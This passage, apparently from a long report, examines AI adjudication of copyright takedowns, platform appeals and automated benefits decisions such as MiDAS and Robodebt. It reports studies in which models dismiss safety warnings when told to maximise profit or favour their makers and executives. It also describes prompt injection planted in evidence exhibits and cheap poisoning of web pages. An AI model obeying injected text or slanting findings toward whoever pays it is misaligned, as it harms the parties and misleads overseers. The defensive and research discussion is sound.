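Platforms could afford to have people read the appeals. Users filed 165 million in the law's first two years, or about 226,000 a day across all the platforms covered. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 2,400 eight-hour shifts a day. The law requires staff to supervise appeals, but a platform might argue that this doesn't mean a person has to read every appeal in full. Under that reading, an employee could supervise appeals by approving hundreds of recommendations an hour.

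Who decides appeals matters most when software makes the same mistake many times. In June 2025, after administrators complained of mass bans, Meta acknowledged that a technical error had wrongly suspended some Facebook groups. Suppose a classifier closes 1,000 accounts by mistake and every user appeals. A separate reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time would restore 800. The same classifier, if it repeated its first answer 95 percent of the time, would restore 50. The platform would then report upholding 95 percent of its decisions, which might look like proof of accuracy.

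A second AI model could do better than the first, but only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. It would also need more evidence, because a model that looks at the same post with the same rules has no way to detect that the user is a police trainer or that someone else was using the account. That evidence can be hard to get, as Appeals Centre Europe found with Meta's suspensions.

Users accept a platform's rules, but they have little choice if their friends or customers are there. They usually lose their account before anyone hears their side, and they bear most of the loss if the platform is wrong. Unlike an arbitrator, a platform that hears its own appeals is reviewing its own work.

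### Faces, voices and fair use

People are also asking platforms to remove AI imitations of themselves. In October 2025, YouTube began offering creators in its partner program a tool that searches for videos with AI-generated copies of their faces. Creators must first prove who they are with an identity document and a short video of themselves. They can then review the matches and ask YouTube to remove them.

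Checking identity works better here than it does for copyright. A scammer can register someone else's video with Meta's Rights Manager, but would find it much harder to pose as someone else. The tool could still match a lookalike or an ordinary clip. As with Content ID, a match doesn't show whether the use is allowed. A creator may have licensed their face to an advertiser, or a comedian may be mocking them.

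The NO FAKES bill would turn such requests into a legal right in the United States. The version introduced in April 2025 would give people control over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove copies that people report and use digital fingerprints to block new uploads of them, which combines a takedown notice with a filter like Content ID. If someone reported a parody, the platform would remove it before the person who posted it could dispute the claim.

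The EU has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. Banning the tools avoids a dispute over each image, but it doesn't remove images that are already online.

Some scholars have proposed that software should judge whether a use is lawful as well as detect it. Niva Elkin-Koren, who co-wrote the study of takedown notices in Israel, argued in 2017 that platforms should build fair use into their copyright filters. If software is already removing videos, a rough check for fair use might save some that nobody would otherwise review. The law professor Dan Burk objected in 2019 that fair use depends too much on context to be written into code. He also worried that people would start to treat the software's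 answer as the law.

AI models have improved a lot since 2019, and one that can read a film review might explain why it counts as criticism. That weakens the first objection. The model still couldn't know about a private license or prove who owns the film. Its safest use would be to pause a claim and ask both sides for evidence.

### How the systems compare

| | Did both sides agree? | Evidence from both sides | When does the losing side lose? | Who bears the cost of a mistake? |
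|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Takedown under section 512** | No | Only if the target replies | Before a hearing | Mostly the target |
| **AI Arbitrator** | Yes | Invited before the decision | After | The wronged party |
| **AI research for judges** | No, and they may not know about it | Yes | Usually after | The wronged party, unless an appeal succeeds |
| **Platform appeals** | Only by accepting the platform's terms | The user's reply, but the platform holds the records | Before | Mostly the user |
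| **Likeness removal** | No | The claimant's, then perhaps the poster's | Before | Mostly the poster |

No system in the table penalizes the decider for an honest mistake. The systems differ in the other three columns, where the AI Arbitrator does best. But it had handled almost no cases by the spring of 2026, partly because both sides must consent. Platforms get millions of cases because they don't need that consent. A company that wanted to increase the AI Arbitrator's caseload quickly would be tempted to write consent into standard contracts, which would remove much of its advantage over a platform.

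### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest rules for permitted systems on uses it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, including AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. According to the Act's introduction, these are proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and humans must still make the final decision. Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, aren't included.

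A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and ensure the system automatically records its operations. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and test that it is accurate enough for its purpose. The court or arbitration body using the system must assign trained people to oversee it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons for the decision.

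These duties would address some of the complaints about current pilots. A company like Learned Hand would have to tell courts in the EU how accurate its tool is, and a losing party could ask what part the AI played. But the Act doesn't require both sides to consent, and it leaves the rules on evidence and delay to other laws.

The rules were due to apply to courts and suppliers from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the law took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new start date for Annex III systems as December 2, 2027.

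It isn't always clear which systems the Act covers. It exempts some tools that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment, as long as they don't profile people. A citation checker would probably be exempt, but a tool that drafts an award probably wouldn't be, even though a person signs it, because it applies the law to the facts. Software that picks which cases are ready for trial is harder to classify. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

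Platform appeals probably fall outside this part of the Act, because a company reviewing its own moderation decisions is neither a court nor an independent dispute service. The out-of-court bodies that review platforms' decisions are closer to arbitration, but their rulings aren't binding, so they may fall outside it too. If so, users would have to rely on the Digital Services Act, which already applies.

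## Which takedown errors would better AI remove?

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to test how accurate they are, but many wrong takedowns have little to do with accuracy. A decision can go wrong in four ways:

- The decider fails to recognize or understand the material.
- The file lacks a fact that matters, such as a license, a contract or someone's consent.
- The operator has set the threshold for removal to protect itself.
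- Someone has submitted false or manipulated evidence.

Better AI should prevent many takedown errors caused by misunderstanding. It helps less when facts are missing or when platforms set thresholds to protect themselves, and it can make false evidence harder to deal with.

### How well does AI understand a case?

Some of the clearest evidence comes from experiments that gave AI models and US federal judges the same cases. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used an appeal against a war crimes conviction. The defendant, a fictional general from the former Yugoslavia, had supplied a force that attacked civilians. He argued that he wasn't guilty because he hadn't directed his help specifically at the force's crimes.

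Other researchers had already given the appeal to 31 judges in four versions. The versions differed in whether the defendant was remorseful or contemptuous of the court, and whether the precedent supported or undermined his conviction. Of these two factors, only the precedent should have counted legally.

Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the precedent supported convicting the remorseful general, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only about 40 percent of the judges did. The judges tended to favor the sympathetic defendant and paid little attention to precedent, whereas the defendant's character did not significantly affect GPT-4o's decisions. Three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own votes, which GPT-4o never did, but the judges had only an hour.

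GPT-4o followed precedent less faithfully than this suggests. It upheld 98 percent of convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76 percent when the precedent went against them. Posner and Saran suspect a bias toward affirming the lower court's decision. That would be a serious flaw in a model that heard platform appeals, where the platform's own software made the original decision.

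Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a more ordinary dispute. A car crash had left a woman with $750,000 in damages for pain and similar losses. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the decider had to choose which state's law applied. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the crash happened. A South Dakota court uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Posner and Saran took to be the state where both people in the car lived. Sixty-one judges had already decided this case too.

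| Decider | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-5 made no mistakes in 200 runs, but these were 25 repeats of each of eight versions of one dispute. They show that it handles this problem reliably, but give little evidence of how often it would go wrong in 200 different cases.

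The judges may not have done as badly as 52 percent suggests. They had 50 minutes and no law clerks. Posner and Saran also doubt that South Dakota's test has only one right answer, since judges must weigh several connections to each state. The judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, but under the designers' reading of the law it should have applied in 46 percent. Some may have thought it unjust to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. If a good judge sometimes bends a rule for that reason, a model that never does is not clearly better.

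Exams for future judges are harder for AI. *Magis-Bench* (2026) contains 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judicial posts. None of the 23 models tested, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 70 percent of the maximum score.

Researchers have since tested newer models on legal work, but not against the US judges. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. *DLawBench* (2026) has models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 act as a lawyer consulting with a client over several turns. None of these studies includes the current leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

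Even the older results are good enough to matter for takedowns. A model that can follow South Dakota's rules on car crashes can also tell *The House of Usher* from a song by Usher. It could also check public facts, such as whether a recording's copyright has expired in a particular country. Bechtold and colleagues found that Content ID ignores this.

### Moderation decisions with no agreed answer

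Decisions about posts are a harder test, because people often disagree about them. *The Gray Area* (2026) studied five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities and found that models did worse on decisions that moderators had disputed. The models also matched moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals. Appeals consist largely of disputed cases, so a model's accuracy on ordinary posts probably overstates how well it would handle appeals.

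Different models can also interpret the same rules differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models, gemma4 and qwen3.5, applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. When their decisions differed, they tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better. Their agreement scored 0.27, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people who know the policy well agree this little, there is no clear standard for a better model to meet.

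Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it with pride, so the same word can mean opposite things depending on who uses it. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested four general models and four systems built for moderation on posts containing three reclaimed slurs, which members of the communities concerned had labeled. Whether a system was built for moderation explained little about its performance. Researchers could steer only the systems that took their policy as written instructions, and adding explicit definitions changed those systems' justifications more than their decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) objects more broadly that models judge a post by how people wrote in the past, whereas a community works out what its rules mean through discussion and appeals.

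Test scores may also overstate the models' ability because researchers discard awkward cases. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation test that combines images and text, removed cases that had too little context or depended on a platform's private information. That makes sense for a test of reasoning, which needs clear answers, but an appeals reviewer can't discard a case because information is missing.

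Evidence on fair use is weaker still. *Incorporating Legal Structure in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which explores how AI might help creators without lawyers, reports that models could spot legal issues but struggled to recall exact rules and reason through several steps. Models have improved since then. Detection software doesn't assess fair use. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) presents a detector that flags a video when its similarity to a known work reaches 0.77. The paper describes a flag as a signal for human or legal review, because a similarity score can't show whether a video has transformed the original into something new.

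### The pianist and the label

Better AI would fix matching errors, in which the software mistakes one recording for another. For example, a pianist might record a Chopin nocturne at home and upload it to YouTube, where the software mistakes it for another pianist's version owned by a record label. Chopin died in 1849, so anyone may play the piece, but each recording has its own copyright. Better AI would tell the two recordings apart because they differ in tempo, touch and the sound of the room.

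Suppose instead that the pianist made the recording for the label ten years ago, and their contract returned the rights to her last spring. The label never withdrew its reference file. When she uploads the recording, the software correctly finds an exact match, but the label's claim is still wrong because she owns the recording.

Even perfect recognition can't catch this error, since the recording sounds the same whoever owns it. A model that searched the web might find the old album page with the label's name on it, which would make the wrong answer look better supported. A letter in the pianist's desk contains the fact that settles the dispute, but someone has to ask her for it and then ask the label whether it is genuine and covers this recording.

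Suppose 1,000 uploads exactly match the label's files, and 50 come from people with a right to use the recording. A system with perfect recognition would flag all 1,000 and be wrong about those 50. If the system also asked every uploader for an explanation and 40 of the 50 could prove their right, it would be wrong about only 10.

Models often decide without asking for missing facts. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions about unemployment benefits. They withheld facts that a competent official would need from 56 percent of the questions. One of these describes a worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, but omits whether coworkers took the same cut and whether the worker objected.

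The right answer to such a question is that more facts are needed. Given the relevant law and guidance but no special instructions, the four AI systems in the test gave that answer 15 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 denied benefits outright in 68 percent of the cases with missing facts, though none of them contained a fact that disqualified the worker. Detailed instructions to look for gaps helped, but not always without a cost:

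| System | Right when the facts were complete | Right when facts were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with detailed instructions | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, with detailed instructions | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, with detailed instructions | 68% | 90% |
| Checklist system | 89% | 89% |

With the instructions, GPT-5.2 identified most gaps but also failed to decide some cases it could have decided. If 1,000 of 10,000 disputes lacked an important fact, the instructions would cut premature decisions in those 1,000 from 700 to 100. They would also add about 1,500 wrong answers among the 9,000 complete cases. Many of those would be needless requests for more information, which do less harm than a wrong decision but would still delay people who had sent everything.

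The checklist system, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did best because it split the work into steps. It lists the facts the law requires, checks each one against the file, and reviews its own check before deciding. A similar list for the pianist might cover who made the recording, who owns it now and in which countries, and whether anyone has given permission.

Afane and colleagues point out that they created the gaps by deleting facts, whereas real files contain vague statements and conflicting stories. Better reasoning alone may not fix how models handle missing facts. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites research in which models silently filled missing details with assumptions 41.1 percent of the time. It also cites a study in which training models to reason made them 24 percent worse on average at knowing when not to answer.

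In 2015, Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Afane and colleagues attribute this to a design that couldn't detect when it had too little information. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes an AI judge that looks for missing evidence before it rules. This would help when software can reach the evidence, but not when the evidence is in a desk, as the pianist's is.

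### When one side pays the judge

A private dispute service might see the pianist once and her label thousands of times. Suppose the label sends an AI dispute service 10,000 cases a year at $5 each, or $50,000 in fees. If each valid claim the service rejects adds a one-in-1,000 chance that the label will leave, each such mistake costs the service $50 on average. Wrongly ruling against the pianist costs it perhaps $1 to answer her complaint. By the same threshold formula that applies to hosts, the service saves money by granting any claim with more than about a 2 percent chance of being valid.

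The label might not know which of its rejected claims were valid. If it blames the service for every loss, rejecting any claim costs the service $50 and granting one costs it at most $1. The service would then do better by granting claims it knew were false, so even a perfectly accurate model wouldn't help the pianist.

A service has the same problem if it fears lawsuits from one side, as hosts do under US copyright law. Who picks the service also matters. Platforms pay most of the costs of the EU's out-of-court dispute bodies, but users choose which body hears their case, so those bodies have some reason to please users instead.

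Better AI can limit the damage from a lopsided threshold by reducing doubt. Even a cautious host will refuse a claim if a model gives it almost no chance of being valid. But some cases stay doubtful. In the earlier example, 95 percent of exact matches are valid claims, so even a neutral service would rule against the pianist before she replies. If her letter cuts the label's chance of being right to 10 percent, a neutral service would rule for her, but one with a 2 percent threshold would still rule for the label.

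An operator can also tilt decisions without setting a numerical threshold. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) asked eight models to review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document paired an ambiguous warning, such as workplace accidents rising from one to two to four over three quarters, with a company expert's reassurance. Each model reviewed the documents with and without a short paragraph telling it that its main objective was to maximize the company's profitability and that it should neither raise routine matters nor miss serious ones.

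Across 3,600 trials, the profit paragraph made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the warning. The share of reports that recommended telling the board about it fell from 74.4 to 60.5 percent. In a separate test, an instruction to put safety first had almost no effect. According to So, the models identified the risk but used the profit goal to justify ignoring it.

The effect varied widely across the eight models. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model hardly moved. An operator can therefore choose a model that resists this pressure or one that doesn't. None of the eight is now a leading model, and the documents were ambiguous by design. According to So, every model flagged clear dangers.

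In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models advised executives whose bonuses depended on the decision. Some models mentioned the bonus openly and treated it as a business reason instead of a conflict of interest. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models describe controversies about their own maker more kindly than those about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (complete favoritism).

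None of these experiments involved disputes between two parties, but an outside auditor could similarly test an AI adjudicator by submitting the same file twice, once with the operator's instructions and once without, and comparing the results. The auditor would need to see the instructions, which companies usually keep private.

### Evidence written to win

Software should be good at catching some false evidence. Lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that AI systems invented, and several faced sanctions, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Two US judges also admitted that staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. An AI adjudicator can look up every cited case in a legal database within seconds, so it should catch invented ones.

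Private documents are harder to check because no database contains them. If a forged letter agrees with everything else in the file, it could not be detected from the file alone, even by a better model. This is a problem for the remedy the pianist needs. Of the 1,000 uploaders in the earlier example, 950 had no right to use the recording. If 10 percent of them sent a forged letter when the system asked, and it accepted one in five of the forgeries, 19 false defenses would succeed. That is more than the 10 mistakes that remained after asking. The total of 29 would still be lower than the original 50, but to catch the forgeries the system would have to check the letters with the label.

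Searching the web for missing evidence could also let parties manipulate what an AI judge finds. At a Harvard Law School event on AI and judges, a speaker described research from Google showing that someone could spend as little as $60 to plant false information in the pages that models learn from. An AI judge that looked up a recording's owner could find a page that one of the parties had put there.

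A party can also write a document to manipulate the software itself. A language model receives both its instructions and the parties' evidence as text, so it may follow a passage in an exhibit that tells it to rule for the sender. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Operators can reduce the risk by having one model extract the facts in a fixed format and another decide from those facts alone. They can also show each side everything the other submitted, so either side has a chance to spot such a passage.

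Claimants can gain an advantage without hiding anything. Someone with access to the same model can privately test many versions of an argument and submit the one that wins most often. A lawyer can't do this with a human judge. The label can spread the cost of testing over thousands of claims, but the pianist has only one claim.

Parties can also have AI write their submissions, and a polished submission can still be weak. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An AI adjudicator might overlook such weaknesses if it favored submissions written in its own style. The label's AI-polished notice could then beat the pianist's plain email even if her evidence were better.

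That is a guess, and one set of exam results shows no clear sign of such favoritism. When four models graded the exam answers in *Magis-Bench*, Claude 4.5 Opus gave its own answers 6.24 points, more than GPT-5.1 gave them (5.89) but less than two Gemini models did (6.74 and 6.97). *DLawBench* still guards against the problem by dropping any grader made by the same company as the model being graded.

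An AI adjudicator couldn't copy that safeguard unless the parties disclosed which model had helped them. Its operator could instead have AI rewrite the losing side's submission in a sample of old cases, without adding any facts, and count how many results changed. If many did, the system would be rewarding style.

### The case for AI adjudicators

Posner and Saran initially thought that good results might justify hope for "cheap, accurate, and tireless adjudicators." The standard AI has to beat is low in takedowns, because nobody reads most targets' cases, not even a tired judge with 50 minutes to spare.

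Cost is the strongest part of the argument. In *Magis-Bench*, using one model to grade another's answers to all 74 exam questions cost between $4.43 and $5.91, or about 6 to 8 cents an answer. If reading a dispute cost 8 cents, reading all 12.8 million Content ID disputes from 2025 would cost about $1 million. A real dispute may involve video, several documents and a reply, so the cost could be many times higher, but it would still be far below a lawyer's fee.

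Cheap review would also affect when a host has a financial reason to check claims. If a wrongful removal costs the host $1, a perfect review at 8 cents per claim is worth its cost when more than 8 percent of claims are invalid. If the host had to count a $500 loss to the target, review would be worth its cost even if only one claim in 6,000 were invalid.

AI could also give people a hearing they don't get now. It could ask the pianist for her contract, pass her answer to the label, and ask each of them a follow-up question in their own language. Afane and colleagues' checklist shows that a system can learn to ask for the right fact. AI could hold this hearing before acting on the claim, which would remove the worst feature of takedown systems without weeks of delay.

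Better AI could also give reasons for takedowns. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research on moderation, describes models that show human reviewers the relevant rule. The survey also suggests that a second model could check a moderator's explanation for vagueness before the user sees it.

But the reasons a model gives may not explain how it decided. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, precedent stopped having a clear effect on its decisions, but it still cited precedent in 89 percent of its explanations. Human judges aren't open about how they decide either, since none of the 31 mentioned sympathy. Reasons are valuable mainly because the losing party can check them against the evidence and reply.

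The last part of the argument is equal treatment. Two pianists with identical contracts should get the same answer, but the judges in the crash case often disagreed about identical facts. A model could do better, but won't necessarily. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, whose work Posner and Saran cite, asked several models to decide the same legal disputes repeatedly. Some gave inconsistent answers to as many as half the questions, even on settings meant to remove randomness. Those models were older, though, and GPT-5 gave the same correct result in every repeat of the crash case.

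### One mistake in every case

A consistent model can also make the same mistake every time. In the crash case, GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time, about as often as the judges did. But it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, perhaps because it always applied the law of the state where the two people lived. The judges disagreed among themselves in six of the eight versions, so a person with the law on their side usually had some chance of winning, while in the Wyoming cases they had none with GPT-4.1.

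A takedown system could do the same to musicians. If an AI adjudicator treated an exact match as proof of ownership, it would decide 95 percent of the matches in the pianist's example correctly, which might look like a good score, but it would be wrong about every musician who had regained their rights.

Using several reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. When three independent reviewers are each wrong 20 percent of the time, a majority vote is wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes are still wrong in 20 percent of cases. Models from different companies would be more independent. Gemma4 and qwen3.5 often read Bluesky's policy differently, and an operator could send the cases they disagree on to a person. But different models may also share biases. The four graders in *Magis-Bench* ranked the models in nearly the same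 order, either because the ranking was correct or because they favored the same kind of answer.

A repeated mistake is also hard to see from inside the company. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) says the people who measure a moderation system's quality usually share its rulebook, training and tools. Their figures can look fine even when the rulebook is wrong. Appeals come from outside the company, because users decide when to complain. They can't show the total number of mistakes, but each error a platform admits raises the known minimum.

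Claimants may find the mistake first. A troll who discovers that the model always accepts a certain kind of document can attach one to every claim. If a hundred people reviewed the claims instead, the same trick would fool some of them and alert others.

One advantage of using a model is that a single pianist's successful complaint can reveal the same error in thousands of cases, whereas correcting a human judge's mistake does nothing for the people in front of other judges. The operator can find and fix those cases by running the corrected system over its old files, but only if it has kept the files and is willing to reopen cases that nobody appealed. It would also have to pay back any advertising money that went to the wrong person, which gives it a reason not to look for these errors.

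## Does human review make automated decisions safe?

The usual remedy for mistakes like the one about the pianist is to have a person check the software's decisions. EU law forbids large platforms from leaving appeals to software alone, and a human arbitrator signs every award that the AI Arbitrator drafts. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that US policymakers are making human review their default safeguard for AI in government, and thinks the assumption behind it needs closer scrutiny.

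A human reviewer can improve an automated decision by reassessing the evidence, finding information missing from the file, or taking responsibility for the result. But a reviewer who applies the same faulty rule as the software will reach the same answer. One who never contacts the pianist won't learn about her contract, and one who can't reject the software's recommendation isn't really responsible for the result.

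In two government programs for recovering benefits, automated findings took effect before anyone had heard the affected person's side. Officials later reviewed the cases that nobody had contested, which no one has done for takedowns.

### 62,784 fraud findings that nobody appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a fraud detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. According to the court opinion in *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, MiDAS searched for discrepancies in the records of people who were receiving unemployment benefits or had received them in the previous six years. When it found one, it started an automated process that included sending the person a multiple-choice questionnaire.

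Grant Bauserman stopped collecting unemployment benefits in March 2014. That December, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him that he had been ineligible, had intentionally misled it, and owed $19,910. He protested on time through the agency's website. Six months later, with his protest still undecided, the agency took his tax refund. In September 2015 it declared its own finding "null and void" and returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, didn't protest at first. He said the agency had sent its notices to an online account he no longer checked because his benefits had ended. Both accounts come from the Supreme Court of Michigan's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

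The agency stopped letting software issue fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed every finding from the MiDAS period that nobody had appealed, and published the results in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
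| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The 93 percent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from an earlier review of about 20,000 of the software-only cases. Associated Press (2017) reported it alongside the 44 percent rate for cases with some staff involvement. The 85 percent rate covers all the software-only cases. The agency was checking its own work and had to refund $20.8 million as a result, so it had little reason to exaggerate the errors.

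The table can't show whether investigators halved the error rate, because it lists only the fraud findings they let stand and omits cases in which they cleared the person. Suppose the software's suspicions were wrong 85 percent of the time in both groups. Of every 373 suspicions, 56 would be right and 317 wrong. If the investigators confirmed all 56 right ones and 44 of the wrong ones, 44 percent of their findings would be wrong, yet they would have caught 86 percent of the software's mistakes. They may also have caught none and received stronger cases. Either way, the agency later withdrew almost 10,000 or more fraud findings that investigators had handled, though fewer people were affected if some had several cases.

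Most of the reversals concerned people who had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. The software had detected a real overpayment and treated it as fraud. Payroll records don't show intent, so the agency needed to ask. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later learned that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks they claimed benefits.

Michigan's review also counted the mistakes that nobody appealed, which YouTube's figures leave out. Appeals resolved 4,955 MiDAS fraud cases. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports 43,928 reversals among the unappealed cases. Even if every appealed finding was wrong, people had appealed only about one wrong finding in ten, although they were accused of fraud and faced penalties of thousands of dollars. Someone with a blocked holiday video has much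 less reason to appeal.

The agency also had a financial interest in penalties. MIRS reports that the fund holding them grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake about the timing of wages on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid social security. The tax office had records of each person's annual earnings, but social security depends on fortnightly earnings, so the system divided the annual figure by 26.

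A casual worker might have earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The system would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. It would then prompt her to prove otherwise. If she didn't, the government would demand that she repay benefits.

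The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. According to the summary of the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description quoted at the start of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023). The commission also thought that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, according to Information Age, an Australian computing magazine. That seems right but incomplete. An officer who looked at the casual worker's payslips would have seen that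 she stopped working in December, but one instructed to divide by 26 would have approved the debt.

People reviewed Robodebt several times. Tribunal members hearing individual appeals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme continued. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it was operating consistently with the law.

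The Ombudsman had relied on officials for information. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. The commission concluded that it didn't have enough admissible evidence to refer either official for prosecution.

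The Government Response counts about 220,000 reviews of people's income before 2017 and about 929,000 afterward. Because of the delay, about four out of five reviews came after the point at which the royal commission thought the scheme's unfairness had become apparent. The response came from a government that had defeated the one that created the scheme, and its tone reflects that, but the figures come from an exhibit that the commission received.

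### What these cases share with takedowns

A benefits agency has more power than a platform because it makes the accusation itself and can take wages and tax refunds. Constitutions also bind it, so people can have due process claims against it that a film critic doesn't have against YouTube. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court let Bauserman and others seek damages for being denied due process. Bridget McCormack, now of the American Arbitration Association, was then chief justice and joined the majority.

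The procedures are still very similar. Both treat silence as agreement and make the target supply the fact that the software lacks. The target may also suffer the loss before anyone looks at that fact. Bauserman did everything the rules required, and the agency took his refund anyway. Human review protects people from this kind of loss only if it happens before the decision takes effect.

### How well do people check a machine's answer?

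The most encouraging recent experiment concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the claimant because the defendant never responded. These are the court decisions most like uncontested takedowns. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people who checked these cases alone with people who had an AI assistant. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every legal requirement they checked, while people with its help matched or outperformed it on most. Assisted reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided reviewers got right.

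Reviewers of default judgments can check a requirement against the documents in front of them, but people do less well when they have no such check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a risk score didn't make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because they anchored on the number. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations at first but then drifted back to their earlier habits, so any benefit from the tool was largely lost.

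*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with people who knew that their AI system was usually but not always right. No method of helping them had an overall advantage, but showing them arguments for both possible answers helped when the AI was wrong, which is a point in favor of hearing from both parties. In the second experiment, people researched the questions online and became more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

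How far this applies to a working moderation team is uncertain. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that much of the research on human oversight uses artificial tasks and indirect measures, and much of the rest is theoretical. People in experiments also rarely have a quota to meet.

Reviewers can do harm as well as good, because they sometimes overrule correct decisions. Let *e* be the share of automated decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *d* the share of right decisions that they spoil. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

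*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*,

so review reduces errors only when *e* is above *d*/(*c* + *d*). Suppose reviewers correct 60 percent of wrong decisions and spoil 3 percent of right ones. These are invented figures, but not implausible for a hurried reviewer. Review then pays only if more than about 5 percent of the decisions are wrong:

| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 0.35% | 3.1% |
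| 3% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 85% | 34% |

Reviewing every decision would make a fairly accurate system worse. It would greatly improve a system like MiDAS, but a third of the findings would still be wrong. The formula counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a wrongful fraud finding is much worse than a missed overpayment, so an agency might accept more spoiled decisions than the formula allows.

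### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

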